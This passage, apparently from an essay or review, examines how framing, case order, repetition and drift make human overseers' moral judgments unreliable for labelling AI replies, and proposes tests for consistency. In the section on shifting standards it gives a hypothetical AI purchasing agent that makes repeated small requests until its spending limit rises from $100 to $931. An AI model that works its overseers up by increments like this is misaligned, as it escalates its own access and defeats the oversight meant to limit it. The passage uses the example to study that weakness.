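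Across all five scenarios, the effect was somewhat smaller for philosophers, but the difference between the groups could have been due to chance. Philosophers were less affected in two scenarios, the shark and the disease. In a discussion below his summary of the study, Wiegmann said that only the difference on the disease problem would remain statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The disease problem still produced the largest effect in both groups.

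This conflicts with Schwitzgebel and Cushman's finding that philosophers did no better than others on such problems. The results may differ because Schwitzgebel and Cushman compared philosophers with other academics, while Horvath and Wiegmann compared them with laypeople. Any advantage might come from years of education in general. Horvath and Wiegmann add that nobody could have predicted which scenarios the philosophers would handle better. A developer would therefore have to test each kind of wording that matters for the work, because someone who isn't swayed by one kind may be swayed by another.

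Other evidence doesn't favour experts either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 2014 study in which intelligence analysts were more susceptible to the disease problem's wording than college students. *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility* reports that extraversion influenced views on free will even among people who had shown their expertise on a validated test of knowledge. This adds to Schwitzgebel and Cushman's work, which relied on philosophers' own reports of their expertise.

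### How often does wording decide the answer?

McDonald and colleagues combined the results of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants to estimate how much moral judgments change when the same option is worded positively or negatively. In the experiments that compared groups, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. If people would otherwise split evenly on an option, and their attitudes follow a bell curve, that means about 60% would favour it in one wording and 40% in the other.

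The true effect is probably smaller. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and many of the published ones were suspiciously close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues adjusted for the weaker studies they estimated were missing, the effect fell to 0.22, equivalent to about 54% and 46%. About 85% of the results came from the disease problem or close variants of it, so they are weaker evidence about moral judgment in general than the number of participants suggests.

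The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of McDonald's co-authors, had already used framing effects to argue that people should not rely on moral intuitions alone. He defines a moral intuition as a moral belief that a person holds without inferring it from other beliefs. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) sets out Sinnott-Armstrong's argument in five steps.

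1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need support from other beliefs.
2. Wherever framing affects moral intuitions, it makes them unreliable.
3. Framing affects people's moral intuitions in many different circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So moral intuitions need support from other beliefs in those circumstances.

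Demaree-Cotton objects to the second step. Eyesight sometimes misleads people too, but they are still entitled to believe most of what they see. Framing effects make intuitions unreliable only if wording or order is likely enough to decide the answer. She estimates that likelihood from the difference between groups given different versions. In one experiment, participants judged whether a man selling a car did something worse by lying about a defect to a friend than to a stranger. In one order 88% said yes, and in the other 66% did. Demaree-Cotton concludes that order decided the answer for 22% of people and that the other 78% would have answered the same either way. McDonald and colleagues report that about 80% of intuitions would stay the same across the studies Demaree-Cotton examined.

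They reply that a gap between groups doesn't show how many individuals would change their answer. If changing the order switched 34% of people from yes to no and 12% from no to yes, the gap would be 22 points, but 46% would have changed their answer. So in the car experiment, anywhere from 22% to 46% of people could change their answer. For the original disease problem, the range is 50% to 94%. Only giving both versions to the same people can narrow these ranges.

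Demaree-Cotton's main point still holds for the car experiment, since at least 54% of people would not change their answer. A person who changes is wrong in only one of the two versions, so if 46% changed, order would cause errors in about 23% of answers across both versions. Sinnott-Armstrong sets no exact limit on acceptable error, but he gives a belief with a 45% chance of being false as an example of one that nobody should hold without further support. But other sources of error would add to the 23%. McDonald and colleagues argue that the acceptable level depends on the stakes. An error rate that is harmless in a survey might be far too high for someone authorising a powerful AI system.

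In *Reliable but not home free?*, Andow (2016) argues that even if people mostly keep the same intuitions when a question is reworded, the framing changes how strongly they hold them. This matters when overseers score replies instead of choosing between two, because a reward model learns from the size of the scores.

The same calculation gives a lower limit on one person's errors. An overseer who changes her answer on 30% of equivalent pairs must be wrong on at least 15% of her answers, whatever the right answers are. The test sets no upper limit, since someone who never changes her answers could be wrong every time.

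McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether wording shifts nearly everyone's answers a little or a few people's answers a lot. A test would be more useful to a developer if only a few people shift a lot. If nearly everyone shifts a little, the test would have the problem Hedge and colleagues described, which is that it is hard to rank people by a bias they all share.

### When an earlier case is a good reason

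A person who changes her answer because of an earlier case may have learned something from it. Suppose an overseer first sees a chatbot falsely reassure a patient about a diagnosis, and rejects the reply. She then rejects the reply to the man whose dog died, because the first case made her think about why people need the truth. She might have approved that reply if she had seen it first. Anyone seeking reflective equilibrium is supposed to revise verdicts in this way, and an overseer who ignored the first case would be a worse judge.

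Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 1,023 participants, nearly all without legal training, to test whether the order of cases affects legal decisions. In the first study, participants imagined being a judge asked by a hospital and a patient who wished to die whether he could lawfully end his life there and donate his organs. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other, but the cases were otherwise identical. In the multiple sclerosis case, 62% granted the request when they judged it first, compared with 39% when they judged it after the depression case. Most participants refused the request in the depression case in either order.

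The second study used a case based on an 1884 trial. Starving sailors in a lifeboat secretly agree to kill and eat the apprentice. In a milder version, the crew draw lots and the captain loses. People judged the apprentice's killers more harshly after reading about the captain, and the effect was larger when Troop and Lagnado repeated the experiment. In their repeat, 71% of people who saw only the apprentice case convicted the sailors, compared with 92% of those who had judged the captain's case first.

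A wish to look consistent doesn't easily explain this result, because the second verdict moved away from the first. The result also doesn't fit the pattern proposed in *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), in which order affects judgments only of acts people normally accept, and only when they have just judged an unacceptable one. Troop and Lagnado considered whether the captain's case reminded people that the sailors could have drawn lots. If it did, people had a good reason to judge the killing of the apprentice more severely.

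If so, telling people about drawing lots should have a similar effect, but it had almost none. When a prosecutor mentioned the idea, 75% convicted, not significantly more than the original 71%. In another study, the prosecutor described a real shipwreck whose survivors had drawn lots. Afterwards, 37% of participants suggested a fairer way of choosing the victim, compared with 9% of those who heard a neutral speech, but the conviction rates were similar, at 68% and 63%. Discussing the case in small groups made no difference either. Troop and Lagnado acknowledge that judging a case may teach people more than hearing about one. But their results give little support to the idea that participants had learned a reason they would otherwise have missed.

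A tester could separate learning from mere influence by letting people revise their answers to both cases at the end. If the order had only determined when they noticed a relevant fact, everyone would have noticed it by then, and the two groups should finish with similar answers. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2012 experiment, which came close to this test, all the philosophers had seen every case before they answered the question about double effect, and the groups still differed by as much as 42 points. That would have been strong evidence against the learning explanation if it had replicated.

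### Deciding which differences should not matter

A tester can count a changed answer as a mistake only after deciding that the difference between the versions is irrelevant. Its irrelevance isn't always obvious, even in the disease problem. Schwitzgebel and Cushman discuss a suggestion by the psychologist David Mandel that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to choose it only in the first.

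Schwitzgebel and Cushman doubt Mandel's explanation because the effect of one wording weakened when people had just answered a problem with the opposite wording. They would also expect experts on framing, who know that the numbers are meant to be exact, to be less affected, but the experts weren't. The second point is stronger, because having just seen the opposite wording might make people realise that the numbers are exact, which would weaken the effect even if Mandel is right.

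Some changes of wording clearly carry information. In *Blame framing and prior knowledge influence moral judgments*, Durham, Rosen and Gronlund (2024) asked 306 people to read about the 1921 racial violence in Tulsa, Oklahoma, which the text called a riot, a massacre or an event. Among people who already knew about it, those who read "riot" blamed Black residents more. A state commission had replaced "riot" with "massacre" in 2018 because it considered the new name more accurate. A tester who treated the two words as equivalent would penalise an overseer for responding to their meanings.

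Suppose a chatbot comforts a man whose dog died by telling him a lie. A tester asks an overseer whether the chatbot was right to comfort him, and later whether it was right to lie to him. If she says yes to the first question and no to the second, she may have been careless, or she may have taken one question to be about the chatbot's kindness and the other about its honesty. The tester can mark her down only by assuming that she should have weighed both kindness and honesty each time.

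The tester could use only differences that nobody thinks are relevant, such as Demaree-Cotton's example of hearing a moral problem described in a Scottish accent. But almost every overseer would probably pass such a test, so it would do little to distinguish good judges from bad ones.

### The dogmatist's perfect score

An overseer can answer consistently and still judge badly. One who approves every polite reply, or rejects every reply that mentions religion, will give the same answer however the question is worded. Either would score higher on consistency than a thoughtful colleague who sometimes hesitates. When a reader of his blog suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider, Schwitzgebel replied that their answers might become more stable without getting any closer to the moral truth.

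To catch dogmatists, a tester could include pairs of cases that differ in a way that should change the answer. An overseer who approves every polite reply, for example, would give the same verdict on a polite true answer and a polite false one. The tester could take the percentage of equivalent pairs on which a person's answers match and subtract the percentage for these other pairs. A dogmatist whose answers always match would score 100 − 100 = 0, while someone whose answers match on 90% of equivalent pairs and 20% of the others would score 70.

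This works for simple rules, but a person with a more elaborate bad rule can still pass. An overseer who thinks lying is wrong unless the victim is a foreigner will tell true replies from false ones and answer consistently however the question is worded. The tester would catch him only by including pairs that differ in the victim's nationality and deciding that nationality should make no difference.

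Choosing judges for their stable answers could also favour some moral theories over others. Schwitzgebel recalled, without giving figures, that ethicists who favoured consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results) tended to show larger order effects than those who favoured theories based on duty or virtue. If this pattern is real, a developer who chose overseers by their consistency on trolley cases would select fewer consequentialists, whether or not consequentialism is mistaken.

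## Should a good judge give the same answer a week later?

People sometimes change their answers even when the wording and order stay the same. Suppose an overseer approves the chatbot's lie to the man whose dog died, then rejects it when a tester shows her the same conversation a week later. She may have thought of a good objection, in which case the change is to her credit. Or she may have been distracted on one of the days, or found the case so close that she could have gone either way. A tester can measure how often she reverses her verdicts by asking the same questions twice, but finding out why she reverses them takes more work.

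### What a reversal proves

Suppose each reply deserves either approval or rejection. As with reworded questions, an overseer who reverses a verdict must be wrong one of the two times. When she repeats a verdict, she may be wrong both times. Her average error rate over the two sittings is therefore

average error = ½ × share of verdicts reversed + share of verdicts wrong both times.

A tester can see when a judge reverses a verdict, but needs an answer key to find the mistakes the judge repeats. The calculation doesn't apply to questions without a single right answer, because both verdicts may be acceptable.

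Fingerprint comparisons have right answers, so researchers can measure how often people repeat their mistakes. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners on pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them they had seen the prints before. The retest included 226 cases in which an examiner had wrongly decided that two prints of the same finger came from different fingers. Examiners repeated the mistake in 30% of these cases, correctly matched the prints in 21%, and mostly called the rest inconclusive.

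Asking again would therefore have exposed 70% of the mistakes. But the examiners also made new mistakes of the same kind on other pairs, so their error rate didn't noticeably improve. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a different examiner would have repeated only 19% of the original mistakes, so asking someone else would expose more of them than asking the same examiner again. Neither check would help as much with overseers who all like flattery, because a lasting preference would produce the same mistake each time.

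### The same dilemmas three times

To test how steady moral judgments are, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people the same six dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated whether the person should do it, from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not). The characters had new names the second time to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

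Between the two sittings, 49% of the ratings changed, by about two points on average. In 14% of cases, the new rating was on the opposite side of the midpoint. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so most were more than small shifts around the midpoint. If the dilemmas have right answers, one of the two ratings in each reversal must be wrong, so people were wrong at least 7% of the time on average.

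Most of the reversals did not come from a few erratic people. The last column of the table shows what would happen if everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing each rating.

| Ratings reversed, out of six | Share of people | Expected if everyone were equally prone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 40% |
| One | 33% | 40% |
| Two | 16% | 16% |
| Three or more | 5% | 4% |

The two columns are similar, so luck could account for most of the differences between people. A developer who used six dilemmas to find steady overseers would mostly pick lucky ones, and would need many more questions to do better.

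A third sitting, about a week later, helped show whether people had changed their minds for good reasons. Someone who has found a good reason should usually keep her new view. But among the 241 participants, the odds of reversing a rating were about five times higher if the person had already reversed it once. This suggests people went back and forth on dilemmas they found hard to settle.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also expected that if reflection caused the reversals, reflective people would reverse their ratings more often. Scores for open-minded thinking didn't predict reversals. People with higher scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test reversed slightly fewer ratings, while people who said they enjoyed thinking reversed slightly more. 16% of participants said that they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it. These people made only slightly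 more than their share of the reversals between the first two sittings (19%).

Each of these tests has weaknesses. A person who is still thinking a dilemma through might change her mind twice for good reasons, and people often don't know why they changed an answer. Together, though, the results suggest that reasoning caused only a minority of the reversals.

Some reversals may be measurement error, for example because participants clicked the wrong number or didn't take an imaginary dilemma seriously. If so, people's real-life judgments could be steadier than their ratings. These errors would still be a problem for a developer, because a reward model is trained on the ratings overseers give, even when those ratings don't reflect their judgments.

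### Choosing who gets a kidney

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, a decision that hospitals actually face. Participants made 60 such choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, in varying layouts to make them harder to recognise.

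In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 25 years of life and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had waited seven, and could work more hours after the transplant. The patients also differed in weight and in how many elderly relatives depended on them. Participants chose the first patient 63% of the time.

People gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time on pairs that nearly everyone agreed about. On controversial pairs, they departed from it around 10–18% of the time across two small experiments, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis. In the larger experiment, the figure was 12–14%, and only five people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

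These percentages are not directly comparable with the 14% for the moral dilemmas. Suppose someone chooses patient A over patient B eight times out of ten. She departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, but two of her answers picked at random would differ about 36% of the time. She was wrong in 20% of her answers if A is the right choice and in 80% if B is, so her minimum error rate is the full 20%, not half of it.

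Boerstler and colleagues found no evidence that people changed their answers because they were rushing. On one controversial pair of patients, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. The researchers also estimated from each person's choices how much weight she gave to each fact about the patients, and used those weights to score each patient. Her answers tended to vary more when the two patients' scores were closer, which made the decision a closer call by her own standards.

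Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can choose either without changing her principles. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the result matters to the patients. A developer also can't leave out close calls, because they reveal the most about where a person draws the line.

### Steady answers and steady principles

In a larger experiment, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. Eight facts described each patient, including the number of children, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the kidney. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session.

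One study defined response stability as the share of times a person gave her most common answer to a repeated pair. On average, people departed from that answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair.

Their other measure, model stability, concerns the principles behind the answers. For each session, they fitted a statistical model to a person's 60 choices to estimate how much each fact mattered to her. They then used the models from two sessions to predict her choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients and compared the predictions:

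model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Someone who weighs the facts the same way every day but wavers on close calls can have high model stability and low response stability. Keswani and colleagues split people at the median on each measure and found 55 with this combination. Another 153 were below the median on both.

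A comparison by Boerstler and colleagues suggests that people's principles vary between sessions. In their larger experiment, models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of possible pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Even models of an imaginary judge who never deviated from a fixed rule agreed only 89% of the time, because 60 choices are too few to determine the rule exactly. The models used to compare different people were also more precise, because they were based on all of each person's sessions. The true difference between people's agreement with themselves and with others is therefore probably larger than seven points.

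Unstable people were also harder for AI models to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's choices and tested it on that person's other choices. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. When they trained a single language model on everyone's choices, the gap was 5 points.

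Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict an answer the person might not repeat. But for people who were unstable on both measures, predictions tended to get worse as time passed after training. Random wavering alone wouldn't cause that decline, so some people's principles had probably changed.

### The steadiest judge may ignore the most

People who took more facts into account gave less stable answers. Keswani and colleagues measured how widely people spread weight across facts using entropy (−Σ p ln p, where p is each fact's share of the total weight). They estimate that weighing four facts equally, rather than two, is associated with response stability about 8 points lower, even when the choices are equally close.

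A developer who selected the most consistent people could therefore end up with people who ignore most of what matters. Suppose one overseer always gives the kidney to the patient with more children, even if that patient's body is almost certain to reject it. She will never waver unless both patients have the same number of children. A colleague who considers all eight facts will find more of the choices close and sometimes change his answer, so he will look like the worse judge.

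The link may be partly an illusion, however. If someone clicks at random, a model fitted to 60 of his choices will assign small, accidental weights to many facts, so he will appear to have considered many facts when he considered none. The people who were unstable on both measures also answered faster than those who wavered but kept the same principles, so some of them may have been careless.

A tester could distinguish a thoughtful judge from someone who clicks at random by checking where each wavers. A thoughtful judge should be steady when one patient scores clearly higher by her own weights and waver mainly when the scores are close, while someone who clicks at random will waver everywhere. The tester could therefore measure steadiness only on choices that should be clear by the person's own standards, then check separately that she responds to facts such as the risk of organ rejection.

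### Steadiness in judging AI replies

People may be even less steady when they compare AI replies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten people judged 75 pairs of replies again after three days. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. A developer could therefore give less weight to slight preferences. The researchers used only the strong ones to test their AI models.

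Removing inconsistent raters can change what an AI system learns. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two sets of ratings collected for training AI systems. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistent raters' answers leaned in one direction, so they didn't cancel out. These results don't show that the remaining raters were right.

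Some inconsistent raters may have no opinion to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study in which many people gave almost random answers when researchers repeated political questions months later. People with no opinion answer to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. But a consistent rater can also mislead a developer if she interprets the question differently than the developer intended. For example, she may take "more helpful" to mean "more informative" every time, when the developer wanted to know which reply was more comforting.

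### How to tell learning from noise

People can give convincing reasons for views they never held, so asking someone why she changed her mind may not reveal the real reason. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of emails should be forbidden, for example, would now see her agreement next to a statement that it should be permitted.

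When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants missed at least one of the reversals, and 53% argued unambiguously for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. An overseer's explanation for changing her verdict is therefore weak evidence of what caused the change.

A lasting change is stronger evidence, but it isn't proof either. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found that false beliefs about one's earlier answers can change political attitudes lastingly. A related paper, *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, reports that the changes lasted at least a week. They were greatest among people who could explain the false answers at length,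 who may have persuaded themselves by defending opinions they didn't have.

A tester can also look at which way answers change. Noise should push people both ways, while a good argument should push them mostly one way. In *Neural correlates of maintaining one's political beliefs in the face of counterevidence*, people read arguments against things they believed. On average, their belief in non-political statements fell by 1.28 points and was still 0.75 points below its original level about seven weeks later. Their belief in political statements fell by only 0.31 points and was still 0.20 points lower at the seven-week follow-up.

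A tester could ask 200 overseers to judge a comforting lie in two sittings, and between the sittings tell half of them how people feel when they discover such a lie. Of the 100 who aren't told, seven might switch from approving the lie to rejecting it and seven might switch the other way. If 25 of the 100 who are told switch to rejecting the lie and three switch to approving it, the information probably caused most of the changes. But misleading information could also move people in one direction, so the tester would still have to judge whether the information was accurate and relevant.

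The tester could show each overseer her two verdicts, without saying which came first, and ask which one she stands by and why. The tester could then check her reason against new cases. If she says that the lie was wrong because the man might discover the truth, she should be more lenient in a case where he could never find out. Her reason is better evidence if it predicts her verdicts on new cases than if it only explains an old one.

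### Which answer should an AI follow?

Keswani and colleagues argue that whether an AI system should follow a person's earlier or later choices depends on why the person changed. They found that people with stable answers relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them. Those people may have grown tired and stopped reading the rest, or they may have worked out what they cared about. The system should follow their earlier choices in the first case and their later ones in the second. Because the choices look the same either way, Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons.

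*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people have preferences at different levels and over different periods, so even an overseer's latest answer may misrepresent her longer-term commitments. For example, she might approve a comforting lie today while still believing that chatbots should be honest. The developer should then point out the conflict and let her resolve it, because neither the date of her approval nor how often she gave it settles which view she would keep.

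If the changes are only noise, neither the first nor the last answer deserves special weight, and the developer can ask several times and take the most common one. If someone gives her usual answer 85% of the time and her lapses are independent, she will give it in at least two out of three sittings about 94% of the time. The majority answer is a better guide to her usual opinion than a single answer, though that opinion could still be wrong.

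For a close call, the developer could let the judge say that the options are about equal, or train on how often she chooses each one. Ghafouri and colleagues think it can be reasonable to treat someone who picks one reply in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for it. But this makes sense only if her answers vary because she is weighing different good considerations. If she tends to pick whichever reply is on the left, the developer should correct for that bias instead.

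A developer could require an overseer to approve an irreversible action on two separate days, and treat conflicting answers as a refusal until she resolves the conflict. If she accidentally approves a bad action 10% of the time, and the accidents are independent, she would approve it on both days only 1% of the time. But if she approves it because of a lasting mistake, she will probably approve it on both days.

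## Can a long series of decisions shift a judge's standards?

An overseer can give the same verdict two days in a row and still have a very different standard a few months later. Suppose an AI agent buys supplies for a company and may spend up to $100 at a time without approval. It asks its overseer to raise the limit by a quarter, and she agrees because $125 isn't much more than $100. It then makes nine more requests of the same kind.

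| Request | New limit | Increase on the last limit | Increase on the original limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $125 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | $156 | 25% | 56% |
| 5 | $305 | 25% | 205% |
| 10 | $931 | 25% | 831% |

The overseer would have refused if the agent had asked for $931 at the start. She ends up allowing it because she accepts any request that is no more than a quarter above the last limit, and that rule sets no maximum. If she compared each request with the original $100 and refused anything above $300, she would refuse the fifth.

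Her idea of a normal amount may also change, so that by the tenth request $931 no longer seems high to her. Psychologists and economists have studied several ways in which earlier decisions can make people more lenient or stricter in later ones.

### When bad cases become rare

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. After the first 200, blue dots became less common for some of the students. By the last 200, these students were calling some dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. Students who kept seeing the same mix of dots didn't change how they judged them.

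The effect appeared even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for being consistent. When blue dots became more common, people became less willing to call a dot blue.

In the version closest to an overseer's work, participants acted as members of an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. After the first 96, some participants began to see fewer unethical proposals. By the end, those participants rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start.

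The same thing could happen as an AI system improves. If training removes most of the flattery from a chatbot's replies, overseers who are looking for flattery may start to reject ordinary politeness. The developer would see almost as many rejections as before and might conclude that the training had failed. Training on the new labels would also make the chatbot curt.

Other researchers have found the effect with different material. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, reports that seeing too many thin bodies can change what counts as a normal weight for women. But rarity often has the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people missed more targets when targets were rare in many earlier experiments, most of which involved searching a picture. An overseer who classifies short replies might therefore become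 stricter as bad ones become rare, while one who searches long computer programs for a rare dangerous line might start to miss it. A developer has to measure which way standards move.

### When misconduct grows slowly

One experiment seemed to show directly that people accept gradual changes they would refuse if made all at once, but one of its two authors no longer trusts it. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people to check estimates of how much money was in a jar of pennies. The jars always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. The others saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14.

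To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the true amount. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but risked a $5 penalty if a random check caught a bad one. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates in the last six rounds. People who had seen the estimates rise gradually approved 52% of these, compared with 24% for the others.

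In a second experiment, 74 people first checked estimates in the same way and then estimated the contents of some jars themselves. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. The gradual rise seemed to have changed what people believed as well as what they would sign, though their guesses were still far below $14.

In 2025, Max Bazerman posted a statement about the paper on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors describe where the data in their joint papers came from. He had taken part in a direct replication of one of the paper's experiments, and it did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that he never had the raw data.

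A developer therefore shouldn't rely on these figures. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) cites other work suggesting that people find it easier to excuse their own dishonesty when it grows gradually, but this doesn't show that they become more tolerant of other people's. The spending example is still a problem, because ten increases of 25% lead to $931 regardless of the psychology. It is uncertain how often real overseers would approve all ten.

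### After a run of similar decisions

A run of approvals can also make an overseer too strict. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2014) studied US asylum judges, loan officers in India and Major League Baseball umpires. According to PBS's summary, *How gamblers fallacy affects your decision making*, people in these jobs were slightly biased against deciding the same way in successive cases.

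Chen and colleagues attribute this bias to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that streaks don't happen by chance. They illustrate it with two sequences of 21 coin flips. In the sequence people tend to imagine, neither side comes up more than twice in a row, while the real one has a run of five heads and a run of five tails. A judge who has just granted asylum several times may likewise feel that a refusal is due, even though the next applicant is unrelated to the previous ones.

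Chen and colleagues found that the bias was stronger after longer streaks, when successive cases were similar or close together in time, and when people had less incentive to be accurate. It was also stronger among less experienced and more moderate decision-makers. The researchers couldn't completely rule out another explanation, that an average case looks weak just after a strong one.

Many overseers judge similar replies in quick succession for a fixed fee, conditions that made the bias stronger. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's replies are acceptable. Ten in a row will all be acceptable about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), but an overseer who has just approved ten may start looking for a reason to reject the next. Most of her verdicts are approvals, so this bias will mostly make her reject good replies, and those errors won't cancel out.

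### Defending a verdict one never gave

People sometimes defend decisions they never made, as many did when Hall and colleagues secretly reversed their survey answers. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The reversals that people missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. Even when people had chosen the most extreme answer, they missed 31% of the reversals.

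Participants argued for the false answers rather than just politely accepting them. Three raters, who didn't know the original answers, read transcripts of the explanations and judged how strongly each person agreed with the statement. For the reversals that people had missed, the raters' judgments correlated at 0.71 with the false answers. People argued mildly in favour when their answer had been changed from mild disagreement to mild agreement, and more forcefully when it had been moved to an extreme.

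Choice blindness could cause an overseer's standards to drift if she uses her past verdicts as a guide. Suppose a clerical error in the agent's records changes the limit she approved from $200 to $400. If she doesn't notice, she may explain to herself why $400 was sensible and then judge the next request against it. The Choice Blindness Lab, which ran the survey experiment, reports that people change their preferences to fit what they believe they chose in the past.

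A tester could show each overseer a list of her own recent verdicts with a few reversed, and count how many of the reversals she corrects. The tester would have to tell her afterwards which verdicts had been reversed, since Strandberg and colleagues found that giving people false feedback about their own answers can change their attitudes lastingly.

### Working beside a biased AI

Overseers may also pick up the biases of the system they work with. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. A small neural network trained on these answers answered "sad" 65% of the time.

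The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", it showed the same tilt. When they trained it on random answers with that tilt, it classified every set as sad. The random answers contained no other pattern to learn, so the network could improve its predictions only by always giving the more common answer. A slight bias that overseers share may therefore do more damage when their labels are also noisy.

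Next, new participants did 300 rounds with the biased network. In each round, they gave their own answer, saw the network's and could then change theirs. The share of their first answers that were "sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of rounds to 61.4% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they had gradually learned its bias rather than copied its answers. The rise was smaller, from 50.5% to 55.3%, among people who believed the network's answers came from another person. People who saw other people's actual answers, and knew it, didn't become noticeably more biased.

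Working with an AI system can also improve a person's judgment. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading right. Those who worked with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, though both had influenced them equally. Asking overseers whether an AI system has changed their judgment would therefore be a poor way to find out.

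People who see twelve faces for half a second have very little evidence of their own, so it may have been reasonable for them to learn from an adviser that seemed competent. An overseer with time to read a reply has more evidence. Glickman and Sharot also didn't establish how long the bias lasts after people stop working with the AI.

Drift can affect how people work as well as what they decide. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the illustration of someone who starts by using an AI system to explore political arguments and ends up sharing its claims without checking them. An overseer could change in the same way, still applying the same standard for accuracy but no longer opening the sources that a chatbot cites. A tester who recorded only the overseer's verdicts might miss this, so it would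 be worth recording what the overseer checks too.

### Hidden anchor items

Exam boards check whether an examiner's standard has drifted by slipping scripts with agreed marks into the pile. A developer could run a similar check by having an overseer judge the same replies, called anchor items, early and late in a series without her knowing that they are a test. If she approves more of them later, her standard has probably become more lenient.

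In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers each to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one written by a person. Some weeks later, the researchers rated another set that included the same human-written idea as an anchor, without having known that an idea would be repeated. Its average rating rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, a change that could easily have been due to chance. Despite the paper's title, the result is better evidence that individual ratings are unstable than that standards moved in one direction.

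The researchers also used the first set of ratings to train an AI system to pick better ideas. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in the anchor's ratings. This correction is sound in principle, because if overseers rate a new chatbot a point higher than the old one but have also started rating the same old replies a point higher, the new chatbot may be no better. Here, though, the correction relied on one noisy rating per person at each sitting.

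A single anchor is almost useless for detecting drift in an individual. Zhang and colleagues put the typical error of one rating at 1.585 points. A change between two ratings includes the error from both, so a tester can be 95% confident that it is real only if it exceeds 1.96 × √2 × 1.585, or about 4.4 points out of ten. If errors on different items are independent, averaging 20 anchors would reduce this threshold to about 1 point.

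The anchors should include many borderline cases, because a small change in standards will show in those. They should also include some clearly good and clearly bad replies. An overseer who starts approving more of both kinds has become more lenient. If she approves more bad replies and fewer good ones, she is more likely to be tired or careless. To stop overseers recognising anchors within one session, the tester could prepare two sets of similar replies and give half the overseers set A first and the other half set B.

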